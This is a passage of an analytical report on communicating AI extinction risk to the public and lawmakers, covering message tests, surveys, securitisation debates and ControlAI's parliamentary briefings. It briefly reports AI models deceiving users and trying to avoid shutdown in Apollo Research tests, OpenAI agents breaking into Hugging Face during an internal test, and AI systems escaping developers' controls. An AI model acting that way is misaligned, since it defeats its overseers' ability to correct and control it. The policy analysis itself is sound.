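Messages about jobs scored highest. Those about children also did well, and more consistently than any others. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had a modest effect, mostly on Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Messages about existential risk came last overall. According to the paper's abstract, they came last in every demographic group, but the detailed results show them last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

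Only three messages represented each theme. The mental health theme scored poorly largely because of one message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. Without that message, respondents picked the theme as best about as often as worst. A better message about extinction might likewise have raised that theme's score.

The method also only ranks messages against each other, so a message about extinction could come last and still worry people. In polls that Trippenbach and colleagues cite, around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. A message that scores highly also may not lead people to act. People in focus groups cared a great deal about jobs, but often thought it was up to them to retrain and rarely connected the danger to politics.

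The paper suggests that the result was poor because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with a danger that has no link to their own lives. The researchers concede that they inferred these explanations from work on other subjects. The backfire argument may avoid some of these difficulties, because a benefits system that stops paying is closer to a minister's experience than human extinction is. The test provides no evidence either way, since none of its six themes described harm to the state developing the AI.

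Two of the four researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, whose June 2025 polling had already suggested that jobs and relationships were the best themes. They present the message test as confirming that finding. They also worry about extinction, so they had no obvious wish to see the extinction message come last.

### What an hour of argument did

A short message leaves no room for an argument. Nate Soares, a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, made a much longer case to an audience at Harvard on 11 March 2026. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then spent 35 minutes discussing counterarguments raised by Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard. Audience questions took another 13 minutes.

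*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what the audience thought before and after the event. The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, if companies went on developing it largely unimpeded. Respondents chose one of seven probability ranges, from under 5% to above 95%.

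About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed both surveys. Their mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which overstates the change. Of the 89, 54 kept the same estimate, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. The people who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most.

| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in percentage points |
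|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The groups are small. The 60% in the first row is nine people, and the fall among experts comes from two people, so it could easily be chance. Participants also judged for themselves whether they were experts, and they reported their familiarity only after the event, when an hour of discussion may have changed how much they thought they had known.

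The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Before it began, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. The median AI researcher in another 2023 survey put the chance of such an outcome at 5%, though that question did not tell respondents to assume unimpeded development. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some people may have felt pressure to report more worry after the talk. The study had no comparison group and no later survey to check whether the change lasted, and one of the two researchers gave the talk.

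The survey also measured agreement but did not test comprehension. Newcomers' confidence in their estimates rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole group. Kestin and Soares think this reflects greater clarity. They may be right, but nobody asked the newcomers to explain the argument or say where a critic would attack it, so the newcomers may just have trusted a persuasive speaker.

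The two studies are compatible, since a warning of extinction can work poorly as a slogan and still persuade people who hear the full reasoning. But neither sampled officials. An overloaded minister is more likely to receive something like the short message than an hour like the one at Harvard, and has to defend any change of mind to colleagues and voters.

People who campaign against AI's present harms sometimes worry that talk of extinction will distract from their cause. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Their three online experiments had more than 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a research programme in Zurich. Participants remained highly concerned about current problems even after reading dramatic warnings. At least among the public, raising the risk of extinction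 does not seem to damage the case for dealing with discrimination or disinformation.

### What is known about legislators

The best evidence on how framing affects people in office comes from American state legislatures. In the study reported in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff 2023), a think tank emailed more than 7,300 legislative offices about AI policy in late 2021. Some emails told a story, others gave expert information, and control emails only described the think tank. The researchers also varied whether the emails focused on economic and technological competition or on ethics. One story described the growing rivalry between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition.

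The researchers counted how many recipients clicked on a link to learn more, or registered for or attended a webinar. Compared with the control emails, stories raised engagement by 34% and expert information by 28%, a difference too small for them to call either better. The competition and ethics emails did equally well. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) adds that this held regardless of party. Legislatures with more staff and resources engaged more, as did those in states with less experience of AI policy.

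A click shows interest but may not lead to anything further. *Local economic data encourages legislators to open emails* (2022) reports a similar experiment about childhood trauma. Legislators who received economic data along with figures for their own state opened the first email 42.6% more often than those who received only the state figures, but the added data made no difference to how many clicked on the policy brief or asked to consult the researchers.

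Neither experiment involved loss of control or extinction, and the one on AI predates ChatGPT. No published experiment appears to have compared the four framings on legislators or ministers, or tested the backfire argument on military or intelligence officials. Even ordinary surveys of officials are scarce. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) mentions only one earlier study of American policymakers' opinions on AI, which asked 690 local officials about uses such as self-driving cars and robotic surgery.

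### Whether to argue from the real worry

Without such experiments, people who brief governments rely on experience and principle. They disagree about whether someone who fears a loss of control should say so or start from something the government already cares about.

The forum post *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative* argues that campaigners should be candid about what they fear, although its writer has since had second thoughts about parts of it. Suppose campaigners who fear a loss of control persuade a government to act only on bioweapons and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). The developers spend billions, fix both problems and comply with the law. They then train more capable systems that nobody can control, and the law doesn't stop them. The campaigners have to return to the same officials and explain that they feared a loss of control all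 along. By then, the officials may feel deceived, and many people will think the problem is solved.

The break-in at Hugging Face began in a test inside OpenAI, so a law that covered only the models a company offers to the public would not have applied to it.

People who borrow a more popular worry may also get it wrong. The post describes a campaign page which claimed that criminals would probably use AI to hack everything, shut down the internet and make society collapse. A minister who showed this to a cyber security specialist might hear that defenders would use AI to find and repair the same weaknesses, and that criminals have little reason to shut down the internet. The minister might then distrust the campaigners on everything else.

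Tantum Collins, who worked on AI at the White House and at DeepMind, takes the other side in *Tantum Collins on what he's learned as an AI policy insider* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023). He observes that cyberattacks and engineered pathogens were national security priorities long before AI made them worse. Officials who work on them reduce some catastrophic risks without describing their work that way. He advises appealing to the incentives policymakers already have. For example, one could argue to an official who worries about China that leading in AI safety brings a country scientific prestige. Collins admits this means being willing to "cheapen yourself a little bit", and says it should not go too far.

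Governments had lost interest in AI safety by the time Jess Whittlestone, of the British think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, wrote *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*. At the Paris summit in early 2025, JD Vance had told his audience that he was not there to talk about AI safety. Whittlestone recommends policies that reduce the risks and also serve another goal. A government that wants growth might pay for AI that speeds up vaccine development, which would also help against an engineered pathogen. One that worries about foreign threats might improve its ability to monitor AI. Preparing for an AI-related emergency makes sense whatever an official thinks about superintelligence.

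Whittlestone insists that the other goal must be genuine, and opposes attempts to "shoehorn in" safety policies under false pretences. She also wants people to keep making the case for AI safety itself, and to have proposals ready for when governments become interested again. Her position is closer to the forum post's than it first appears, because both reject deception and want officials to hear the real argument at some point.

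In the discussion under the post, a supporter of gradual measures argued that they are more likely to succeed than a drastic strategy. The commenter assumed an 80% chance that AI advances slowly enough to give some warning, and that gradual regulation works half the time in that case and never otherwise. That gives gradual regulation a 40% chance of success, compared with 5% for a drastic strategy that the commenter assumed works 5% of the time whether or not AI advances that slowly. The arithmetic is right, but the 5% is a guess about how governments would respond to a candid warning, which is what the two sides disagree about.

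Trippenbach and colleagues would start with the harms AI already causes. They argue that public anger about chatbots and teenage suicides could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. Governments could later use the same powers against catastrophic risks. They compare this with environmental policy, which grew out of separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy. They admit that lawmakers might stop at age limits for chatbots.

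Tying safety to another priority works best when the safety measure requires little sacrifice and serves both goals. It is harder to find an existing priority that would justify delaying a profitable model or keeping one out of the armed forces. To take those steps, officials probably have to accept that developers may be unable to control the model, and they cannot weigh that claim if their advisers have talked only about prestige or vaccines. An official may also back a testing programme for national prestige, then drop it when it delays a launch that would bring more prestige.

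### When a warning makes AI more attractive

Presenting AI safety as a national security issue is tempting because it brings money and urgency. Political scientists call treating an issue this way securitisation, and secrecy and exceptional powers often follow. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) summarises the theory, which comes from Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde. In their view, an issue becomes a security issue only when people successfully present it as a threat to survival that calls for extraordinary measures. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) adds that the audience, such as a legislature or the public, has to accept this description.

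An audience may accept a different threat from the one the speaker meant. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* analyses 25 statements by government agencies, scientific bodies and the media, and finds two ways of talking about AI. Speakers who name an adversary make extraordinary measures seem legitimate, while those who talk about risk tend to recommend prevention through ordinary regulation. The backfire argument does not fit neatly into either group because it describes a danger to the nation without naming an enemy, and a security official could easily add one.

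*Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on Leopold Aschenbrenner's case for an American lead in superintelligence, draws on the political scientist Nathan Sears. Sears argued that twentieth-century states failed to remove threats to human existence because they put defending the nation ahead of defending humanity. On this view, people who describe AI as a matter of national survival help to bring about the race they say they are observing.

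A government that believes AI is powerful but doesn't believe it is hard to control has good reason to want more of it. In the two-state illustration, where a safe lead was worth 10 and a loss of control −100, racing against a restrained rival made sense only if the chance of losing control was below 9.1%. If ministers conclude from a briefing that the lead is worth 50, and nothing else changes, the limit rises to 33%. If they also learn that losing control of such a powerful system would be five times as bad, the limit falls back to 9.1%.

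Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, predicts that warnings about AI will lead the US government to fund it for military use. He writes that the government has done this with every technology it has become convinced was important in the past hundred years. He thinks the people giving the warnings made the same mistake before with entrepreneurs, by drawing them into building AI. DeepMind found early investors among people who worried about superintelligence, and OpenAI's founders drew inspiration from the same arguments. Landau-Taylor is hostile to the movement behind the warnings and sees no good reason to expect superintelligence soon, but his history of the companies does not depend on either view.

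*The Perils of Overhyping Artificial Intelligence* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Kahn, 2021) describes an older precedent. In 1983, the US military's research agency began a ten-year, $1 billion programme in machine intelligence to stay ahead of rivals. The Pentagon came to regard it as a failure, and funders avoided large investments in AI for years. The episode supports Landau-Taylor's claim about how the government first reacts. It also shows that military enthusiasm can collapse when the technology disappoints, although today's systems are much more useful than those of the 1980s.

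Evidence from public opinion is weaker. In the nine-country survey *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), people who saw AI as riskier were more likely to support its military use, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. They may have feared what rivals would do with AI and wanted their own country to keep up, or they may have called AI risky because they thought it was important. The survey did not test how people responded to a warning, so it cannot show that warnings increase support for military AI.

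Some military writers argue against framing AGI as a race. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the US Marine Corps University, urges leaders to stop thinking of AGI as another arms race and to see it as "an existential contest for the future of human civilization". But the article also calls AGI the ultimate asymmetric weapon. An officer could conclude from it that the contest is against a rival that has the weapon, and recommend building one first.

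*AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative* guesses that intelligence officials will hear points about capability ten times more loudly than points about danger. If that is even roughly right, a briefing that spends forty minutes on what AI can do and five on whether anyone can control it is a risky way to teach the backfire argument.

### Secrecy, and the case for security institutions

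A security response can also cut officials off from the people who understand the problem. *Locked Down*, a 2026 essay on AI policy by Leicht, argues that this has begun in the United States, mostly without new laws. By his account, the administration stopped Anthropic from giving more organisations access through Project Glasswing and told OpenAI to hold back its 5.6 models temporarily. When officials felt left out of a decision about Anthropic's Fable 5, they imposed export controls that took the model off the market. Companies now ask before they release anything, because they fear something worse if they don't.

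Executive Order 14409, on AI and cyber security, gives the National Security Agency (NSA) a central part in deciding which models count as a security matter. It also creates a nominally voluntary arrangement under which the government sees models before anyone else and has about four weeks to reach a decision. Leicht expects that the agency will rarely need to forbid a release, since it can delay it by taking longer over its tests. He also expects secrecy to lead to more secrecy, because once the important information is classified, intelligence agencies can say that only they know enough to make decisions.

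Leicht imagines the questions a security official would ask an AI company. Could people strip the safeguards out of an open model? Could a customer find a jailbreak? Could a rival copy the model by studying its answers, or steal it from a data centre? These are sensible questions, but they all concern who might get hold of the model. An official could get good answers to all of them and still not know whether the model will do what its developers intend.

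That information often comes from outside the government. After the break-in at Hugging Face, two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined what OpenAI's agents had done. Leicht would be much less comfortable if an overconfident intelligence agency with little expertise had investigated instead. Classified findings would also be hard for legislators and independent scientists to check.

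However, security institutions also have long experience with dangerous technology. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) traces modern risk analysis to nuclear engineers who worked during the arms race with the Soviet Union. One of them, Chauncey Starr, had helped develop the Hiroshima bomb. He later proposed limiting the risk from nuclear power to about 100 deaths per million people a year, roughly the risk that people accept in everyday life. The Pentagon still has a safety standard, MIL-STD-882, that requires engineers to eliminate hazards where possible and defines how much of the remaining risk is acceptable.

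If defence officials applied such standards strictly, they might treat AI more cautiously than its developers do. No developer could yet show that an advanced model met such a limit, so officials would have to keep advanced models out of critical systems until one could. Someone who accepted the backfire argument would want much the same policy, but officials could adopt it without having heard of superintelligence.

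Khlaaf and Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, argue that AI companies and some AI safety organisations use the supposed race with China, and speculative talk of existential risk, to justify looser standards. They also accuse these groups of taking over engineering terms such as "safety case" and stripping them of meaning. In engineering, a safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Starr worked during a real arms race and still insisted on limits, so rivalry alone does not excuse a government from setting them. He also thought that in a democracy, technical experts should measure the risks and society should decide which ones to accept.

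Leicht also accepts a role for security agencies. He considers the dangers real and some government control inevitable, but tries to limit how much of that control is exercised in secret. He wants civilian agencies to stay involved, Congress to pass a basic law soon, and independent evaluators to become good enough that the NSA cannot claim to be the only competent judge. He also suggests a body like the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes and can demand evidence but does not regulate airlines. Its investigators routinely consider whether the aircraft itself failed, whereas an intelligence agency examining an AI incident would be more likely to begin by looking for an attacker.

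## What happens when lawmakers are briefed directly

Since late 2024, the campaign group ControlAI has told British politicians that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, then asked them to sign a public statement that mentions extinction. This warning came last in the American message test. By mid-May 2025 the group had briefed more than 70 parliamentarians, and about one in three had signed.

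Leticia García Martínez, who leads this work, described those months in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025). Just over a third of the politicians were MPs, a similar share sat in the House of Lords, and the rest belonged to the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. She estimated from her conversations that 80–85% of them were only somewhat familiar with AI, and had typically used ChatGPT for a simple task such as help with a speech. Her organisation offers these briefings, so it has some incentive to find that lawmakers need them.

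### Inside a briefing

ControlAI started without contacts in Parliament. García Martínez first looked for politicians with a known interest in AI, but this was slow, so she began writing to others. More of them agreed to meet than she had expected. When someone didn't answer, she wrote again, often several times. She reports that nobody was angry and some people thanked her. The meetings lasted about 45 minutes, usually with two ControlAI staff present.

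The briefers have little authority of their own, so they begin by citing people who have more. García Martínez found that if she said AI could cause extinction, politicians would ask how, and she would have to defend the claim before explaining anything. Instead, she shows them a 2023 statement in which AI scientists and company heads said reducing that risk should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The politicians read the list of signatories, which includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known AI scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

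Some politicians reply that the executives are exaggerating to attract investors. García Martínez considers this a fair concern, but answers that Hinton left Google to speak about the dangers, and that some employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to criticise their companies. That is good evidence that the warning is more than marketing, but sincere people can be wrong, and it doesn't explain why they are worried.

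The briefers next explain how AI is trained, telling politicians that it is "grown, not built", because some believed that an engineer must have programmed everything a system does. They also quote a guess by Dario Amodei of Anthropic that people understand perhaps 3% of how these systems work. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, a sequel, García Martínez recalls that parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that nobody had programmed AI systems to deceive their users or resist being shut down.

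The briefers turn to loss of control only after that. They use a 2024 paper by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and a report in The Times about a version of ChatGPT that tried to avoid being shut down. The researchers set up these situations on purpose, so the results show what a model can do but give little evidence of how often it would do it in ordinary use. The briefers also try to prevent the common misunderstanding that a system would have to be conscious or evil to scheme against its developers.

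Objections at this stage often reveal a belief the politician had not mentioned. One politician told the briefers that a company's board would stop a dangerous project because that is a board's job. García Martínez suggests asking whether boards always prevent harm. A staff member said ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, and that even those weren't very good. Others pointed out that governments had failed to keep even videos of suicide off the internet, and doubted that governments could control something far more powerful. García Martínez replies that this is a reason to act before a technology is released.

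She also compares AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers have to demonstrate safety before the public uses them. Anyone who rejects the comparison has to explain either why those rules are too strict or why AI is different. The comparison doesn't depend on any forecast about superintelligence, so it is useful with sceptics. However, nobody can yet demonstrate that a very capable AI system is safe, so applying the same rule strictly would stop the most advanced projects. A politician might agree to the rule without noticing this.

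To show that voters care, the briefers bring newspaper articles and a YouGov poll that ControlAI helped to run. In that poll, 87% of Britons wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release. García Martínez describes many replies to objections, but she does not mention presenting the arguments of experts who think a loss of control is unlikely. A politician could therefore leave a briefing able to explain the worry well without knowing which part of it a critic would dispute.

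García Martínez ends her briefings by asking for support, then asks whether a colleague might be interested too. She now mentions possible next steps earlier, after one parliamentarian interrupted an explanation to complain, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." She treats signatures, introductions and offers to host events as more reliable signs of support than compliments, because politicians are polite and rarely tell a visitor that a meeting wasted their time.

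### How support grew

When ControlAI first showed its statement to MPs and their staff, the MPs and staff predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". The first ten supporters were the hardest to find. The number then rose steadily with each round of briefings. Once 40 or 50 had signed, supporters began introducing colleagues, and new signatures took less work. By February 2026, García Martínez had held 140 introductory briefings, 126 with parliamentarians and the rest with staff alone, and more than 100 parliamentarians had signed.

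The most detailed assessment of the campaign is lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* on the Effective Altruism Forum. It counts 125 supporters by 5 May 2026, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures, after more than 160 meetings. About 48.5% of politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting, up from one in three a year earlier.

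That rise could have two causes. If the 48.5% covers 140 politicians, about 68 signed. If 23 of the first 70 had signed by May 2025, about 45 signed later. These may all have come from the next 70, in which case nearly two in three of that group signed. The briefings may then have become more persuasive, or it may have become safer to sign once colleagues had. Alternatively, some of the 45 may have been people from the first group who took longer to decide.

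Many supporters were probably not persuaded in a meeting. Even if all 160 meetings had been with new people, a success rate of 48.5% would account for only about 78 of the 125 signatures. The others may have signed by email or before their meeting began. lgonza estimates that emails from constituents led directly to between five and ten signatures. The gap also fits García Martínez's account of support spreading between colleagues, but a politician who signs because a trusted colleague did may never have heard the argument explained.

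The programme has also expanded abroad. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (2026), by the group's head, Andrea Miotti, gives a total of 279 lawmakers briefed by March 2026. The table combines the report's figures with lgonza's from about two months later.

| Country | Reported reach | Staff briefing lawmakers |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | More than 160 meetings and 125 supporters | About three |
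| Canada | 100 lawmakers in about nine months | One |
| United States | 18 members of Congress, and staff in more than 90 congressional offices, in about nine months | The equivalent of 1.2 full-time |
| Germany | No separate total | One |

### What supporters did next

The House of Lords then held two debates in January 2026. Lord Fairfax secured the first, on 8 January (Parallel Parliament, 2026). One peer feared there might be only five years to protect humanity from superintelligence. Another speech, reported in Westminster Brief's *AI Systems Risks*, called on the government to publicly recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and promote an international ban.

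The second debate was about an international moratorium. Parallel Parliament records a speaker citing the Warnock committee, which proposed a 14-day limit on research with human embryos long before scientists could reach it. The example counters the objection that it is too early to regulate something that doesn't exist. It is less useful as a guide to enforcement, because a state can inspect a fertility laboratory more easily than it can tell how capable an unfinished AI model will become.

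Ministers acknowledged the subject but did not accept the demand. The government replied to the first debate by pointing to up to £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI controllable, and said there was considerable debate about when superintelligence might arrive (Parallel Parliament, *AI Systems*, 2026). Later that month it told peers that people disagreed about how to define superintelligence and whether it was achievable (Westminster Brief, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). When peers asked about AI legislation in July, the government pointed to a "regulation for growth Bill" (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Ministers may have understood the warning but thought the danger too uncertain to justify a law.

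The campaign's most active supporter in the Commons has been the Labour MP Alex Sobel. In March 2026 he and MPs from several parties proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's help, to a government cyber security bill. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency that threatened critical infrastructure, national security or many lives. It would also require a report on what might cause such an emergency, including superintelligence. The Commons had not considered the amendment by the time of lgonza's assessment in May.

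This is a practical response to the backfire argument, since it would let the state turn off systems inside its own borders. It would apply equally to an attack by criminals, so an MP could support it out of concern about misuse. It assumes that the government would notice the emergency in time and know which computers to turn off.

On 8 September Sobel introduced a bill, written by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence. According to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, the bill covers AI that could seriously damage British security because it can displace or get around the human authorities responsible. People who broke the ban could go to prison, and the government would have to seek a worldwide ban. In his speech, Sobel described such a system as "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres, under no one's command". This is close to a pure form of the backfire argument,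 because it involves no foreign enemy.

Sobel introduced his bill as an individual MP without government backing, and such private member's bills very rarely become law. The bill is still stronger evidence of his concern than his signature is. He has spent parliamentary time on the subject twice, and he argued under his own name in PoliticsHome that ministers should treat superintelligence as a national security priority and include AI safety in Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies.

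Most supporters have done less. lgonza credits the briefings with 20 public statements about extinction risk by May 2026, which came from at most 16% of the 125 supporters.

In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed banning superintelligence and pausing advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. ControlAI had been giving a draft bill to congressional offices of both parties, Miotti wrote in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. No public evidence links ControlAI's meetings to the Sanders bill. Sanders's office explained the bill by pointing to recent incidents in which AI systems escaped their developers' controls, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026).

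### Testimony in Canada

ControlAI's only staff member in Canada helped bring about a series of parliamentary hearings, where Miotti and the AI researcher Connor Leahy testified. Unlike a private briefing, testimony is on the record, other witnesses can contradict it, and members hear one another's questions.

In an answer recorded by openparliament.ca, Leahy told members that companies' research departments advertise building superintelligence as their main goal and that their staff boast about it at parties. He wanted governments to prevent superintelligence first, at home and through international agreements, and then work out how to regulate AI with both useful and dangerous applications. He said that even just acknowledging the risk in public would be a start, because it would begin to stigmatise building superintelligence.

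This addresses the doubt reported in Washington about whether companies were trying to build superintelligence. It is less relevant to someone who believes they are but assumes they will stay in control. Most of the witnesses Miotti lists come from organisations that campaign about the dangers of advanced AI, so the hearings may have given members a narrower range of opinion than exists among researchers. But his list is incomplete, and other witnesses may have disagreed.

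Canadian politicians then signed a stronger statement than the British one. It asks Canada to negotiate a "trust but verify" regime that would prohibit superintelligence, according to AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI*. Its supporters include Conservative and independent MPs, at least seven senators, and one Bloc Québécois MP who signed on behalf of the party's members. In Britain, García Martínez found that a politician's party mattered less than their background, such as experience with computer science or a child who works in technology. The issue may be too new for parties to have taken sides.

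### What a signature shows

A politician who signs the British statement commits to less than the word "extinction" suggests. The first sentence says that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads have called for reducing the risk of extinction, which is true whatever the signatory thinks of the risk. The statement then describes the benefits of specialised AI and adds that "Superintelligent AI systems would compromise national and global security." It ends with a call for the government to introduce the binding rules it promised for the most powerful systems. A Labour MP could sign in support of the party's promise, while an opposition MP could sign because the government had not kept it.

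The sentence about security comes closest to the backfire argument, but it leaves unclear whether the danger is an enemy using superintelligence or nobody being able to control it. Since writing the statement, ControlAI has also started calling for a prohibition, which signatories did not agree to by supporting regulation.

Miotti's report treats the signatures as proof that directly engaging politicians works. The one thing they clearly show is that politicians will sign a statement about extinction, contrary to what some people predicted. Before the campaign, lgonza found only one serving legislator anywhere who had signed such a statement, US Representative Ted Lieu. It is hard to believe that more than 100 British politicians would have signed one in the same period without being asked.

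The briefings may not have changed what those people thought, since some may have been worried already and waiting for something to sign. Viscount Camrose, whom ControlAI lists as a supporter, is a former minister for AI. There was no comparable group of unbriefed politicians, so nobody can say how many would have become concerned anyway while AI was constantly in the news. ControlAI could have found out by briefing half of those who accepted an invitation immediately and the other half three months later, and surveying both halves in between.

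MPs made up 42% of García Martínez's introductory briefings, which means she met fewer than 60 of the 650. Those who gave up 45 minutes to hear about AI were probably more curious about it than those who ignored her emails, so the success rate of about one in two cannot be applied to the rest of Parliament.

The figures also come from people who want the campaign to succeed. García Martínez works for ControlAI, and lgonza and a co-writer belong to Torchbearer Community, which ControlAI staff helped found. The two co-writers also gave ControlAI a chance to comment on their draft. They disclose this and invite criticism. They also concede that a signature is not a policy and that they cannot measure what would have happened without the briefings.

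lgonza's main finding is that ControlAI recruited politicians unusually quickly, at about 94 a year. lgonza compares it with eight other British campaigns, including one for a referendum on EU membership, which had better connections and a far more familiar cause and signed up 87 MPs in about a year. The rate for ControlAI is counted from December 2024, but García Martínez's first briefings took place that September. Counting from September lowers it to about 75 a year.

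The claim that ControlAI was more efficient than a similar climate campaign, Zero Hour, is also uncertain. ControlAI gained about 31 supporters a year for each person working on Parliament. Zero Hour gained about 45 a year with one or two such people, or between 22 and 45 each. The comparison is fairly good evidence that a small team can reach many politicians without famous supporters or friends in Parliament. The campaigns that changed the law or the constitution also had large public movements behind them.

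### Ministers' offices and international bodies

Meetings with people in government seem to go less well. The head of CeSIA, a French think tank on AI safety, has spent about two years meeting ministers' advisers and officials of European and international bodies. Most senior people in those meetings had never discussed losing control of AI, and at international forums at least a third lacked a basic awareness of the subject. Some officials in charge of AI for a government did not know what a jailbreak was.

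After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, advisers became more interested in cyberattacks but rarely asked about other dangers. Many wondered whether the announcement was just hype. CeSIA's head would reply that Anthropic is very good at marketing and had somewhat exaggerated what the model could do, but that the underlying trend was real. Admitting the exaggeration gives advisers more reason to trust the speaker.

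Advocates sometimes choose not to warn officials about AI's risks. About ten organisations, most of which had signed a public call for limits on dangerous AI, prepared a joint submission to an international consultation. It named no risks because the organisations worried that officials would dismiss the whole document if they disagreed with one. CeSIA hesitated for two weeks, then refused to sign and sent its own submission. Of the 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI, about 7% mentioned something like loss of control, and under 1% described it in terms of extinction or humanity losing power.

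These are also an advocate's impressions of private meetings, but they suggest that we can learn only so much from the British signatures. A backbench MP can sign a statement without committing anyone else, while an adviser who agrees that AI might escape control may have to recommend spending money or delaying a product. CeSIA's head expects almost nothing from a single half-hour meeting with a minister's chief of staff, and thinks officials need to hear the same message several times from independent people. ControlAI sends many emails, but by February 2026 García Martínez had held 140 first meetings and only about a dozen follow-ups.

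### What experiments suggest about changing officials' minds

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a briefing on loss of control changes an official's beliefs. The nearest evidence comes from other subjects. *How Research Affects Policy* (Jonas Hjort, Diana Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments involving 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one, mayors and other officials were willing to pay to learn the results of studies, and changed their beliefs when they saw them. In another, the researchers told a randomly chosen group of mayors about evidence that reminder letters persuade people to pay their taxes. This made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters.

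A short explanation can change what a government does, at least when the policy costs little and its benefits are easy to demonstrate. The letters bring in money, and a mayor who dislikes the results can stop sending them. Advice to slow down a profitable technology has neither advantage, and there are no trial results from other countries to show a minister that following it prevents a loss of control of superintelligence.

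In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023), Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville found that people who work on development policy changed their views more when a result was better than they had expected than when it was worse. They also paid too little attention to how uncertain the result was. If officials respond to evidence about AI in the same way, they will be quicker to accept that it can speed up public services than that their own systems may be unsafe. They may also repeat a striking test result without its margin of error, as British ministers did in their letter about Mythos.

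Experiments on voters suggest that one conversation has a more modest effect. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla found that a ten-minute doorstep conversation shifted attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 53rd. Those voters already had views on the subject, however. Most of the politicians ControlAI met had barely thought about superintelligence, and in the Harvard audience the newcomers changed their estimates most. A view formed in 45 minutes may also be easy for the next visitor to change.

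### The other visitors

Lawmakers also often hear from technology companies. Several MPs and their staff told García Martínez that companies frequently lobbied them about the benefits of AI, and that it was refreshing to hear about the risks. Lord McNally, who sits on the Lords committee for communications and digital matters, said in June 2026 that its briefings "seemed to come from two directions", and he mentioned the technology sector first, according to Parallel Parliament.

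Companies have far better access to ministers than campaigners do. lgonza used official disclosures to count at least 530 meetings about AI between British ministers and the industry from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025. The campaign group ControlAI had about one. At the science and technology department, the industry had 314 meetings, about five a week, and outnumbered everyone else by 8.7 to 1. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind alone had 37.

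Those totals leave out meetings with MPs, special advisers and civil servants, which departments do not have to disclose in the same way. They also don't show what was discussed. A minister responsible for technology has to meet technology companies, and some of the meetings may have been about data centres or the companies' own safety tests. The pattern is similar at the European Commission, where 84 of 97 senior-level meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics, according to the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory.

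In Washington, Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon together employed 299 federal lobbyists in 2024, according to another advocate's figures, which García Martínez quotes. ControlAI's American team would be outnumbered about 250 to 1, although the companies' lobbyists also work on tax, competition and many other issues. Technology companies and investors also planned to spend up to $200 million before the 2026 midterm elections through two super PACs, political groups that can raise unlimited sums. They aimed to unseat politicians who did not support AI development strongly enough. A member of Congress convinced by a briefing would have had to weigh acting on it against the risk of becoming a target.

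In the LessWrong discussion of García Martínez's first post, one reader concluded that if a few campaigners can win over politicians with a frightening message, lobbyists with more money and a pleasant message should be able to win over many more. Another reader replied that this would be true only if politicians believed whoever reached them first. The signatures cannot show which reader is right, because nobody has asked the signatories to explain the argument after hearing an equally careful case from the other side.

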